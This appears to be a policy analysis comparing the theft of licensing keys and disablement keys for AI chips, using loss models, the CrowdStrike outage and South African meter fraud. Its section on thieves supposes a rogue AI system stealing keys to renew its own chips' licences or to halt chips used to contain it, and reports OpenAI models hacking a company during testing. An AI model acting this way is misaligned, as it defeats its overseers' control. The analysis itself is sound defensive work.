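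The thieves might still profit from the locked harvesters. The contact said that they had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the machines would be worth something as spare parts even if the consultants failed. DW notes that some American farmers had already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's restrictions on repairs. People who want control of their own machines may thus create tools that thieves can use on stolen ones.

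The lock was of little use to the dealer because it did not bring the machines back. A government that locked smuggled AI chips would be more satisfied with this outcome, because it aims to prevent their use rather than to recover them.

### An accidental mass shutdown

The best measure of the harm from stopping many computers at once comes from an accident. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors business computers for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but the disruption lasted for days because this did not restart the machines that had already crashed.

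The failure affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. But the insurer Parametrix estimated that it disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cost those affected $5.4 billion, an average of $43.6 million each. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that the failure hit every airline in the Fortune 500 and about three quarters of the top banks and healthcare organizations.

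The losses were also uneven. Delta Air Lines put its cost at $500 million, more than 11 times the average (Chapman, 2024, *Delta CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*). Insurance covered little of the total. Fortune (2024) cited forecasts of insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion. Most of the cost therefore fell on companies that had bought the software and were not at fault.

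According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the machines that crashed ran Windows and a recent version of CrowdStrike's software, and were online during the 78 minutes before the company withdrew the update. Computers that stayed off until then were safe. Forged halt commands would also mainly hit owners who keep their chips online and up to date.

The faulty update also hit cautious customers. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on its main software, so that others would discover any problems first. But this update was of a different kind, which went straight to every customer so that the software could respond quickly to new threats. An AI company might similarly test each firmware update for weeks before installing it and still have no protection from halt commands, which are meant to work fast.

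CrowdStrike promised better testing and said it would release such updates gradually, starting with a small group of machines. These measures help against accidents because the sender wants to avoid damage. A thief with a disablement key would skip the tests and send the command to everyone at once. Only limits built into the chips, such as a mandatory delay, would constrain the thief.

This comparison has other limits. CrowdStrike wanted its customers to recover and could tell them exactly what had gone wrong, whereas an attacker might send new halt commands during the repairs and could choose the worst possible day to strike. But the crashed computers ran airlines, hospitals and banks directly, while many AI chips do work that can wait. Stopping a training run for three days would lose a company time and money, but it would not strand thousands of airline passengers. Parametrix's figure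 is also only an estimate, and it excludes losses outside the Fortune 500.

### Electricity meters

Electricity meters are the closest parallel to AI chips with licensing and disablement controls, because a thief can forge both credit and disconnection commands for the same meter. A prepayment meter accepts an encrypted code for a set amount of electricity and cuts the supply when the customer has used it up, much as a chip would stop working when its license expired. Many newer meters also let the power company cut the supply remotely, as a halt command would stop a chip.

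Power companies want remote control of meters mainly because of unpaid bills. Anderson and Fuloria explain that a company normally has to get a court order and send a team to replace a debtor's ordinary meter with a prepayment one. With a smart meter, it can make the change from its office. This control has legitimate uses, as a disablement key would for a regulator, but it is dangerous if others get hold of it.

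South Africa has one of the longest records of problems with prepayment electricity meters. It introduced them widely in the 1990s and had about 4 million prepayment customers by 2011. Prepayment cut the cost of collecting money from about 10% of turnover to about 5%, but customers kept looking for ways to get free credit. People in Soweto noticed that their meters added the maximum credit whenever the voltage fell to between 160 and 180 volts. The meters' British designers had never tested them at voltages that low. The power companies discovered the fraud only after customers began throwing chains over 11,000-volt power lines to cause the drop, and they had to replace 55,000 meters.

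A flaw in Soweto's electricity meters made a key unnecessary. A similar flaw in AI chips could defeat licensing even if the issuer protected its key perfectly. The power company also could not fix installed meters by sending them a message, and chips with a hardwired public key would pose a similar repair problem.

A more recent fraud more closely resembled the theft of a licensing key. Eskom, South Africa's state-owned power company, has used an Online Vending System since 2008 to issue the codes that customers type into their meters. Investigators found that somebody had breached the system's security controls and used it to generate illegal codes in bulk, according to MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached*. Eskom suspected some of its own staff, and *Eskom tightens controls after online vending system fraud* (Moyo, 2025) also attributes the breach to insiders.

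The fraudulent codes were worth billions of rand (a billion rand was then a little over $50 million), according to BusinessTech's *Eskom reins in huge prepaid electricity blunder* (2025). Eskom put its total loss from electricity theft in one financial year at about 23 billion rand, or roughly $1.2 billion. That total includes theft by customers who bypassed their meters, so it is unclear how much of it came from fraudulent codes.

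It is also unclear when the fraud began. Eskom disclosed the breach with its annual results in December 2024, and in July 2025 it described its efforts to strengthen the system (SAnews, *Eskom strengthens system against fraudulent tokens generation*, 2025). It said in September 2025 that it had largely contained the breach, and in January 2026 that there were no new problems (Burger, 2026). Recovery took at least nine months from the disclosure, even though Eskom owned the vending system and was the legitimate supplier of the electricity.

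There is no public evidence that anyone copied Eskom's keys. The insiders seem to have used the real vending system to produce valid codes that nobody had paid for, so the meters accepted them. Keeping a licensing key in a hardware security module would not prevent this kind of fraud, because an employee with access could use the module to sign extra licenses. The issuer would also need to compare the licenses the module had signed with those regulators had approved.

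Power companies can detect such fraud more easily than an AI regulator could. Since the 1930s, some have installed meters on the lines that supply a few dozen houses. If those houses together use more electricity than their own meters record, somebody is stealing. A regulator could not do the same, because it does not supply the computing power. It might learn how much electricity a data center uses, but not whether the chips inside were running on genuine licenses. A regulator might also feel less urgency, because it would lose no revenue from a forged license, whereas a power company loses money with every forged code.

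Anderson and Fuloria's warning about forged disconnection commands was a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than the actual frauds in South Africa. They thought an attacker might not even need the keys that sign commands. Some smart meters accept as many as 200 instructions, and a weakness in software updates, tariffs or billing could be enough to cut off the supply. They estimated that replacing 100 million meters in Europe would take five years and cost about $20 billion. Data center staff could replace chips much faster than contractors could visit that many homes, provided the chipmaker had enough new ones to sell.

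Forged credit is more common than forged disconnection, probably in large part because more people benefit from it. Millions of households would like cheaper electricity, but hardly anyone outside a war or an extortion scheme gains from cutting off a city. Forged licenses for AI chips would have fewer potential buyers, but each could pay far more than a household. A saboteur would also have fewer owners to attack, and one data center can contain thousands of chips.

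When a household uses forged electricity credit to cook or heat water, the main damage is to the power company's income, whereas the harm from a forged chip license depends on what the buyer computes. That harm could be trivial, or the license could enable a military project that export controls were supposed to prevent. Households also don't depend on forged credit, because they can often bypass their meters altogether, as Eskom's figures reflect. If a chipmaker made its license check very hard to bypass, smugglers would have fewer alternatives, and a stolen licensing key would be worth more to them.

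## Comparing the size of the two losses

Counting chip-days, each of which is one chip running or standing idle for one day, gives a rough comparison of the two thefts. A stolen licensing key adds chip-days of computing that the issuer meant to prevent, while a stolen disablement key takes chip-days away from the chips' owners. The count measures the size of each loss once a thief uses the key, but not how likely either theft is.

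The loss from a stolen licensing key is N × s × t, and the loss from a stolen disablement key is F × r × d.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Unauthorized chips that the thief supplies with forged licenses | 450,000 |
| s | Share of those chips that licensing would otherwise have kept off | 1 (all of them) |
| t | Days they run on forged licenses | 365 |
| F | Chips that obey the stolen disablement key | 10 million |
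| r | Share of F that the forged command stops | 1 (all of them) |
| d | Average number of days a halted chip stays off | To be found |

N is 450,000, an estimate cited by Tavenner of how many chips smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them ran for a year on forged licenses, the loss would be 450,000 × 1 × 365, or about 164 million chip-days. A fleet of 10 million chips that stopped completely would lose as much in about 16 days.

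In general, the two losses are equal when d = (N × s × t) ÷ (F × r). The licensing theft accounts for more chip-days if the average outage is shorter than this, and the disablement theft does if it is longer. Because d is an average, a value of 10 days could mean that every chip is off for 10 days, or that the issuer restores chips at a steady rate over 20 days.

### How many chips a key could stop

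The figure of 10 million is only a round number. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. With a fleet of that size, the two losses are equal after about eight days of complete outage instead of 16.

The 20 million is also an estimate. The underlying data, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, covers chips delivered and ready to install, some of which may not be running yet, and does not subtract retired chips. Most of its estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

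It also seems unlikely that one key could stop all 20 million chips, since the five designers include Google, which mostly uses its own chips, and Huawei, which is Chinese. A key that worked on every NVIDIA chip seems more plausible. Epoch AI's estimates for each NVIDIA model add up to about 9.5 million chips sold between January 2022 and October 2025, which is close to the first example's fleet of 10 million. Stopping 9.5 million chips would match the licensing loss in about 17 days.

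None of these chips has a disablement key today, so they stand in for a future fleet of chips that do. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power. If chipmakers added a disablement control to every new chip, it could therefore cover most of that power within about two years.

Chips also differ in power. An NVIDIA B200 can perform about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, while Google's TPU v5e can perform about a fifth as many. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. A year of work on the smuggled chips therefore equals about 11 days of work on all the world's chips. This is higher than eight days because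 the smuggled chips are more powerful than average.

The world total has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, so chips added that year made up two thirds of the year-end total. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued through 2026, the total would now be about 2.7 times what it was a year ago. The same 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only 1.1% of it, and a complete outage would take four days to lose as much computing as they do in a year. If smuggling grew as fast as legal sales, it would still take 11 days.

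### What an outage costs in money

At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, halting 10 million chips costs $480 million a day. Actual prices are higher. In mid-October 2026, neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, halting 10 million chips costs about $660 million a day, and halting 20 million costs about $1.3 billion.

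The H100's price is a reasonable average for the whole NVIDIA fleet. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median advertised prices for November 2026 of $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for those released between 2020 and 2023. About 2.5 million of NVIDIA's 9.5 million chips belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Pricing those at $5.45 and the rest at $1.60 gives a total of about $600 million a day, compared with $620 million if every chip is priced at the H100's $2.74.

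The rental price leaves out much of the damage, including lost training progress. Suppose a thief halts 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in a training run, and the operator needs four hours to restart the run on the other 9,000. Those 9,000 chips lose 1,500 chip-days. If the last saved copy is two hours old, all 10,000 chips also lose two hours of finished work, or another 833 chip-days. The model counts only the 1,000 halted chips, so it leaves out about a fifth of the true loss if they stay off for 10 days and 70% if they stay off for one day.

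Rental prices also leave out the harm to services that depend on the chips. A hospital or a bank may lose far more in an hour than it pays to rent the hardware. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, or more than $600 for every computer that crashed worldwide, which is far more than the price of renting an office computer for a few days. Rental prices don't account for damaged trust either. Customers whose chips had been disabled once might switch to a supplier whose chips had no disablement key, even if those chips were slower.

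A large outage would change the rental price itself. Chips were already hard to rent in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that no H100s were available on demand from February to April, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. If a thief halted even a tenth of the world's chips, their owners would bid for the remaining nine tenths, and people whose own chips still worked might have to pay more to rent extra ones.

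In other ways the rental price overstates the loss. Some chips are idle anyway, halted chips use less electricity, and owners can do some of the work later. An owner who normally keeps 80% of its chips busy could make up for a 10-day outage by running all of them for 40 days, if the work can wait that long.

At the same price, a year of computing on 450,000 unauthorized chips is worth about $10.8 billion. That is roughly what the users gain, but it doesn't measure how much worse off a government is because they have the computing. The $1.3 billion a day is a loss to people who were entitled to their chips. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore would not show which theft does more harm.

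### Which inputs change the ranking

The next table starts with a fleet of 20 million chips that all stop for an average of 10 days, then changes one input at a time. The 10 days is an assumption about how long re-keying might take, since nobody has re-keyed AI chips after such an attack.

| Case | Licensing loss (million chip-days) | Disablement loss (million chip-days) | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
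| Starting case | 164 | 200 | Disablement |
| Forged command stops half the fleet | 164 | 100 | Licensing |
| Owners recover in six hours | 164 | 5 | Licensing |
| Forged command destroys the chips | 164 | 5,500 | Disablement |
| License theft goes unnoticed for three years | 493 | 200 | Licensing |
| Licensing would have stopped only half the chips | 82 | 200 | Disablement |
| 211,000 unauthorized chips | 77 | 200 | Disablement |
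| 1.09 million unauthorized chips | 396 | 200 | Licensing |

In the starting case, the disablement loss is only slightly larger than the licensing loss, so modest changes reverse the order. The licensing loss is larger if the forged command stops less than 82% of the fleet, if the average outage is shorter than 8.2 days, or if the unauthorized chips run for more than 444 days. It is also larger if there are more than about 548,000 unauthorized chips, a number well within Epoch AI's range for smuggling (the last two rows show the ends of that range). If a government approved an extra 100,000 exports because it trusted the licenses, and a thief then unlocked those chips too, the licensing loss would also be larger.

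Of these variables, only s cannot reverse the ranking by itself, because it starts at its maximum and lowering it shrinks the licensing loss, which is already the smaller one. If smugglers could bypass the license check on half their chips, or if half were older chips without one, the stolen key would make no difference to those chips and the licensing loss would fall by half. But a lower s can offset a fall in the disablement loss. If licensing would have stopped only half the chips and the forged command also reaches only half the fleet, the licensing loss is 82 million and the disablement loss is 100 million, so the disablement loss is again slightly larger.

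The least realistic assumption in the starting case is that the thief can halt every chip. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share of chips is similar, a thief who halted every chip at all five for 10 days would cause a loss of about 142 million chip-days, which is still less than the licensing loss. A thief with a key to NVIDIA's chips could not do even that, because Google relies mostly on its own chips, which Epoch AI estimates provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents.

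The law could also limit how many chips a forged halt command reaches. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms only on exported chips. If halt commands also worked only on exported chips, a forged command could reach at most 28% of the total. Based on Epoch AI's 3% figure for smuggled computing power, the outage would then have to last 39 days to match the loss from a year of forged licenses, compared with 11 days if the command worked on every chip.

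Recovery time has the widest range of all the inputs. Owners who can load genuine resume orders by hand might recover in six hours, but a command that blows fuses inside the chips would leave owners waiting for replacements. Since two thirds of the computing power that existed at the end of 2025 was new that year, replacing all of it at that year's rate of production would take 18 months. The average owner would wait about nine months, even if every new chip went to a victim. The loss would be about 5.5 billion chip-days, more than 30 times the licensing loss and about 1,100 times the loss from a six-hour halt. The size of the loss therefore depends more on whether a halt command can destroy a chip than on anything else in the table.

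For stolen licensing keys, the most variable factor is how long the forged licenses keep working. Three years of use causes three times the loss of one year if the number of chips stays the same, but a thief's customers would probably keep buying more. If they add g chips a day, the loss over t days is N × t + g × t² ÷ 2 (with s equal to 1), so the loss from the added chips grows with the square of the time. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or about 767 a day. At that rate, the loss after three years would be about 950 million chip-days, nearly six times the loss in the first example. A complete outage of a fleet of 20 million chips would cause the same loss in 48 days, but the fleet would be much larger after three years, so an outage then would reach that loss sooner.

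An issuer has some control over how long a stolen licensing key stays useful and how long owners take to recover from disablement, but reducing one loss can make the other the larger of the two. Aarne and Petrie's expiring updates could limit the use of a stolen licensing key to about three months, which would cut the loss from 164 million chip-days to about 41 million. If the chips also had a halt command, a thief who used it on a fleet of 20 million would cause that much loss in two days, so owners would need to recover within that time to keep the disablement loss below the licensing loss.

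### Why chip-days do not measure harm

The model weights every chip-day equally, but a small number of chips can do most of the harm. Suppose a secret project uses 5,000 chips with forged licenses for 90 days to develop a weapon. That is 450,000 chip-days, less than 0.3% of the licensing loss in the first example. A fleet of 20 million chips would lose as many chip-days in a 32-minute outage, which many owners would hardly notice.

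Most unauthorized chips would probably do ordinary commercial work, such as running chatbots. Their harm also depends on how many one buyer controls, because chips scattered among hundreds of small companies are hard to combine to train one large model. The evidence from smuggling is mixed. One Chinese vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. But the two largest alleged diversions, of about 80,000 and 50,000 chips, account for more than 80% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of cases. Those chips may be spread among many buyers or held mostly by a few.

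The loss from a halted chip varies just as much, depending on what the chip was being used for. It might have been generating cartoons, training a model that its owner was about to abandon, or helping a hospital read scans. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the leading AI companies, so a complete outage would also interrupt a lot of work unrelated to the most advanced research. For a few owners, even a short outage could be dangerous.

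A more complete model would multiply each loss by the average harm per chip-day. In the starting case, the licensing theft would do more harm if an unauthorized chip-day were, on average, at least 1.22 times as harmful as a halted one. The average harm of an unauthorized chip-day could depend almost entirely on one unlikely event. If there is a 1% chance that somebody uses the unlocked chips to cause $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, about the rental value of 20 million chips for 7.5 days. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected damage is $1 billion, or about 18 hours of rental. No one can estimate such a chance to within a factor of 10, so this guess creates more uncertainty than the fleet size, the rental price and the number of smuggled chips combined.

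A stolen disablement key could also lead to deaths if a thief used it to forge a command that halted chips during a war or natural disaster. But a thief who wanted that outcome would have to time the command and reach the right chips, whereas a thief who sells forged licenses could contribute to a disaster without intending to or knowing about it.

### Gradual and sudden losses

The two losses also build up at very different speeds. Completely halting 20 million chips for one hour wastes as many chip-days as 450,000 unauthorized chips use in almost two days. The table shows both losses over time, assuming that the thief unlocks all 450,000 chips on the first day and every halted chip returns after 10 days.

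| Time since the thief first used the key | Chip-days run on forged licenses | Chip-days lost to the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19,000 | 830,000 |
| 1 day | 450,000 | 20 million |
| 10 days | 4.5 million | 200 million |
| 100 days | 45 million | 200 million |
| 444 days | 200 million | 200 million |
| 3 years | 493 million | 200 million |

The disablement theft looks worse for more than a year. The licensing theft overtakes it only because the chips using the stolen key keep running long after the owners of the halted chips have gone back to work. Which theft looks worse therefore depends on whether the losses are compared after 100 days or after three years.

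The difference in speed also affects how much of each loss can be prevented. Owners and the issuer have a strong incentive to restore halted chips quickly, since each hour saved prevents the loss of about 830,000 chip-days, but most of the loss may come before they can agree on a response. The licensing loss leaves far more time to respond. If an issuer discovered the theft after 100 days and could make the chips reject the stolen key, it would prevent nearly three quarters of the first year's loss, though it could prevent almost none if the key were hardwired.

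In this model, a stolen disablement key causes no loss unless the thief uses it, while the loss from a stolen licensing key starts as soon as a customer loads the first forged license. The loss from disablement is also much easier to measure, because owners could report within days how many chips had stopped and for how long. An issuer could know within hours that its customers were losing 20 million chip-days a day to a halt, and still be unaware of a larger total loss from forged licenses that had begun two years earlier.

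## Who is worse off under each theft

Chip owners are at greater risk from a stolen disablement key, while a stolen licensing key would do more to undermine the issuer's policy. For everyone else, which theft is worse depends more on circumstances, and a few parties could benefit from a theft they had no part in.

### Which key each thief would want

Petrie considers two kinds of attacker, a well-funded secret project and a nation-state, and assumes that both want to unlock chips. Most thieves who have a use for AI chips probably would want to unlock them, but some would rather disable other people's chips.

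| Thief | Likely first choice | When the other key would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Licensing key | The chips have only a halt command, and the same key can undo it |
| AI developer denied chips | Licensing key | A short delay to a rival would decide a race |
| Extortionist | Disablement key | The thief knows dealers who would buy forged licenses |
| Hostile state | Licensing key if it is short of chips | It has enough chips of its own and wants to disrupt others |
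| Insider | Licensing key | The motive is a grievance, not money |
| AI system acting against its developers' wishes | Licensing key | It wants to stop chips that people are using against it |

A smuggler wants locked chips to work, so a stolen disablement key would help only if it could also sign orders to resume chips that the issuer had halted. If resume orders need a separate key, smugglers have no reason to steal the disablement key.

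An AI developer that cannot buy chips legally needs working chips for months. If it were 180 days behind a rival, halting the rival's chips for 10 days would still leave it 170 days behind. With forged licenses for 10,000 H100s, it could train its own model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in AI training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than that has "high impact capabilities". Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is twice that, so the developer would still be well behind today's best models unless it had more chips or better methods.

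Some developers in this position would also risk halting their own work. Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud companies, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), although the US rule of November 2026 on remote access may have reduced that number since. A forged command that stopped those clouds would also halt their Chinese customers' work.

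An extortionist would probably choose the disablement key, but might not earn more from it than from the licensing key. An owner who rents out 100,000 chips at $2.74 an hour each loses $6.6 million for each day they are off. If recovery without the thief's help takes 10 days, and the owner sees a 60% chance that the thief will turn the chips back on as promised, the owner should pay no more than about $39 million. A thief who instead sells licenses for 10,000 smuggled chips would earn $50 million if each chip costs $30,000 new and resells for 1.5 times as much, and the thief gets a third of the markup. Selling licenses takes longer and requires dealers but is easier to keep secret, so the thief's contacts may matter more than the potential income.

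Which key a hostile state would rather steal depends on whether it wants to catch up or to disrupt. The two thefts could have very different effects on the US lead over China in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which gives the United States 7.2 times as much. Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing power. If the 10% includes those chips, and licensing had kept them all off, the United States would have 10.8 times as much. Using a stolen disablement key to halt every US chip for 10 days would then reduce the ratio, averaged over a year, only to 10.5, while using a stolen licensing key to forge licenses for the smuggled chips would reduce it to 7.2.

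A state that wants to catch up would gain far more from the licensing key than from the disablement key. Using the disablement key for a mass halt would also invite retaliation, and the issuer could halt the state's own imported chips if they accepted halt commands. A state with plenty of domestic chips would have less to fear from that and might value a disablement key as leverage, though using it would reveal the theft.

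An insider can steal only what they can reach, and would be one of few suspects if anyone noticed. A mass halt would start an investigation within hours. False licenses would be harder to notice. If the issuer signs 50,000 licenses a day, an employee who adds 500 false ones raises the total by only 1%. The insiders at South Africa's power company similarly produced extra electricity credit and did not cut anyone off. An employee with a grievance might prefer to stop chips, and one who thought the controls were wrong in principle might publish the licensing key.

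An AI system acting against its developers' wishes is the most speculative of these thieves, though OpenAI models did hack another company during testing in July 2026. With an expiry-based switch, a regulator could stop such a system by refusing to renew the licenses of the chips it ran on. A system that stole the licensing key could renew them itself, but the operator's staff could still turn off the power. The key would therefore matter most on chips whose operator did not know what was running on them or did not want to stop it. A disablement key could let the system halt chips that people were using to contain it, but doing so would alert them.

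### Who loses most

| Affected party | A thief uses the licensing key | A thief uses the disablement key | Usually worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners and cloud companies | Little changes until re-keying | Chips stop, and owners lose work and income | Disablement |
| Companies that rent chips | Little changes until re-keying | Work stops, and they cannot restore the chips themselves | Disablement |
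| Chipmaker | Demand may rise, but so may export restrictions | Customers lose trust and may claim damages | Disablement |
| Issuing government | Restrictions fail, perhaps unnoticed | The economy suffers, and the controls become unpopular | Licensing for its policy, disablement for its economy |
| Countries that import chips | Some escape restrictions, others may face tighter ones | Chips stop, and only the issuer can sign orders to restart them | Disablement |
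| The public | A small chance of very great harm | A larger chance of outages, mostly short | Depends on the chance of a catastrophe |

The company that loses work in a halt is often not the one that owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mostly on Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that both developers own very little of the hardware they use. A customer that rents 10,000 chips might get back $6.6 million in fees for a 10-day outage, which could be far less than it loses by releasing a product late. The customer also depends on the cloud company to load the issuer's resume orders.

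Cloud customers depend on a few owners. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Customers that can run their programs on several makers' chips would be safer. A stolen key that worked only on NVIDIA chips would leave most of Google's fleet running, and that fleet has about a quarter of the world total. But customers of other cloud companies would all try to rent Google's chips at once, and moving a large program to another kind of chip takes time.

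The chipmaker has already been paid for smuggled chips, because someone bought them from it or its distributors before they were diverted. If forged licenses made smuggled chips more valuable, smugglers would try to buy more, and the chipmaker might sell more. But if the government responded by banning exports of the affected model, the chipmaker would lose those sales and many legitimate ones. A forged halt would hurt the chipmaker more directly. Customers could blame it for building in the control, and foreign buyers could switch to suppliers whose chips lacked it. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling, in which countries stop relying on one another's chips, among the risks of regulating AI through computing power.

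Forged licenses harm the issuing government by defeating the purpose of its controls. A forged halt command does not enable any smuggled chip, and might even stop a few. But after a costly outage, companies and voters could press the government to remove halt commands from chips altogether, which would also benefit smugglers. The government would at least make that decision openly and could tighten export rules at the same time, whereas it cannot compensate for forged licenses it does not know about.

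Countries that import their chips have fewer options in an outage. All countries other than the US and China together have about 18% of the world's AI computing power. A country with only a few thousand chips may have no spares, and if they all came from one maker, a single key could stop all of them. The country would also have to wait for a foreign issuer to sign resume orders, and the issuer would be under pressure to restore hospitals and companies in its own country first.

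If a licensing key were stolen, countries that the issuer refuses to supply could benefit, since smuggled chips would work there. Countries that had accepted restrictions in return for chips could lose. Belfield proposes an agreement under which only states with AI regulation certified by an international agency could import advanced chips. With forged licenses, other states could run smuggled chips without accepting the regulation, so members would get less for complying, and some might question whether to continue.

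Most people would notice a large forged halt, because services they use would fail, but they might never notice forged licenses. Which theft is worse for them depends mainly on how likely someone is to use unauthorized chips to do catastrophic harm.

### The issuing country's exposure

If the United States held a disablement key that worked on all American AI chips, a thief who stole it could do far more damage in the United States than in China. For example, SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in the world, while Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China.

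Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. From Huawei's chip sales, they inferred that it probably holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, so a one-day outage there would lose about as much computing as a two-week outage at Horinger. The 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

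A stolen American key could not stop Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, or other Chinese sites that use only Chinese chips. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) described a report that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had finished such a site and switched on part of it. One gigawatt is more than three times the 286 megawatts that Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger's AI buildings, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the Z.ai site may have been far from full.

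China's safety from an American key comes with much less computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as NVIDIA. The United States has about 7 times as much AI computing power as China, but only about 2.3 times as much total data center capacity, which includes sites that do not run AI (56 gigawatts against more than 24, according to Everlyn and colleagues). A disablement key would therefore expose the United States in the area where its lead is larger.

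Having so many chips in a few places could also help with recovery. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large sites, some still under construction, account for about 27% of the world's AI computing power. An issuer with a current contact list could reach the operators of all these sites within hours, and each operator could restore thousands of chips at once, but owners of the other 73% would be harder to help.

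The issuer could protect its own country by putting halt commands only on exported chips, but this would move the danger abroad. About 28% of the world's computing power is outside the United States. China has about 10 percentage points of that, much of it on chips without American controls, so the chips at risk would be mostly in allied and other importing countries. Because theft of the key would then mainly hurt foreigners, the issuing government might spend less on protecting it. Importing countries could reasonably ask to share control of the key, or for American chips to carry the same halt commands.

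### Misuse and the ability to pause

Licensing is better at controlling who can use a chip than what they use it for. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip cannot reliably detect malicious use, because the same computation can help someone defend a computer system or attack one. A regulator that learns a dangerous group has obtained chips can refuse to renew their licenses, but this won't stop the group if it has forged licenses.

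The effect would depend on how many chips the group needed. Adapting an existing model for a harmful purpose may take only a few, which the group could rent or replace with older chips that have no license check. Training one of the most powerful models takes so many chips that money, electricity and secrecy are likely to be obstacles even with a stolen key. Forged licenses would probably help most with projects that need hundreds or thousands of chips and cannot easily get chips without a license check.

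A stolen licensing key could also undermine a pause in dangerous AI development. Al Ramiah and colleagues want such a pause to rest on technical limits in chips, tracking of chips and their users, and laws, and say it would collapse if any one of these were missing. A stolen key would defeat the licensing part of the technical limits, but inspectors could still look for chips that had disappeared from a registry. They might have little time, because the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could reach a limit of 10^25 operations in a month.

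Aarne and Petrie describe a related difficulty they call the missing chips problem. A government might claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret data center. Other governments could restore trust by verifiably refusing to issue more licenses for those chips. This works only if they are sure that nobody has stolen a copy of the licensing key, which no issuer can prove. Even a false rumor of a theft could therefore make countries doubt that the others were still pausing, and someone who wanted the pause to end might start such a rumor.

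Stealing a disablement key would not by itself make it easier to train a dangerous model in secret, but it could still make AI development less safe. Aarne and Petrie worry that, to get ahead, developers might devote too little computing power to supervising their AI systems. A company that lost half its chips to a forged halt command would have a stronger reason to cut supervision, especially if its competitors' chips were still running.

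### When one state escapes shared rules

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out whether two rival states would keep an agreement to limit AI development. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, and winning a race to develop AI is worth W. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is c, and if it does not, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. Breaking the agreement pays only if

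W × (1 − c) × p > 1.

With their example values of 1.5 for W and 10% for c, a state would gain from breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning, p, were above 74%. If the other side would quickly discover a violation, p might be 60%, and breaking the agreement would be worth 0.81, less than the 1 from keeping it. If a stolen licensing key let the state build up a lead in secret, p might rise to 80% and the value of breaking the agreement to 1.08. If the state could also stop its rival's chips with a stolen disablement key, p might be 95% and the value 1.28.

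The values of p after each theft are only illustrations, and the result is sensitive to W. If W is 2, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make breaking the agreement worthwhile. If W is 1.5 and governments think a race has at least a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement is not worthwhile even if victory is certain barring a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is simplistic. It assumes, among other things, that a state considers losing the race as bad as a catastrophe.

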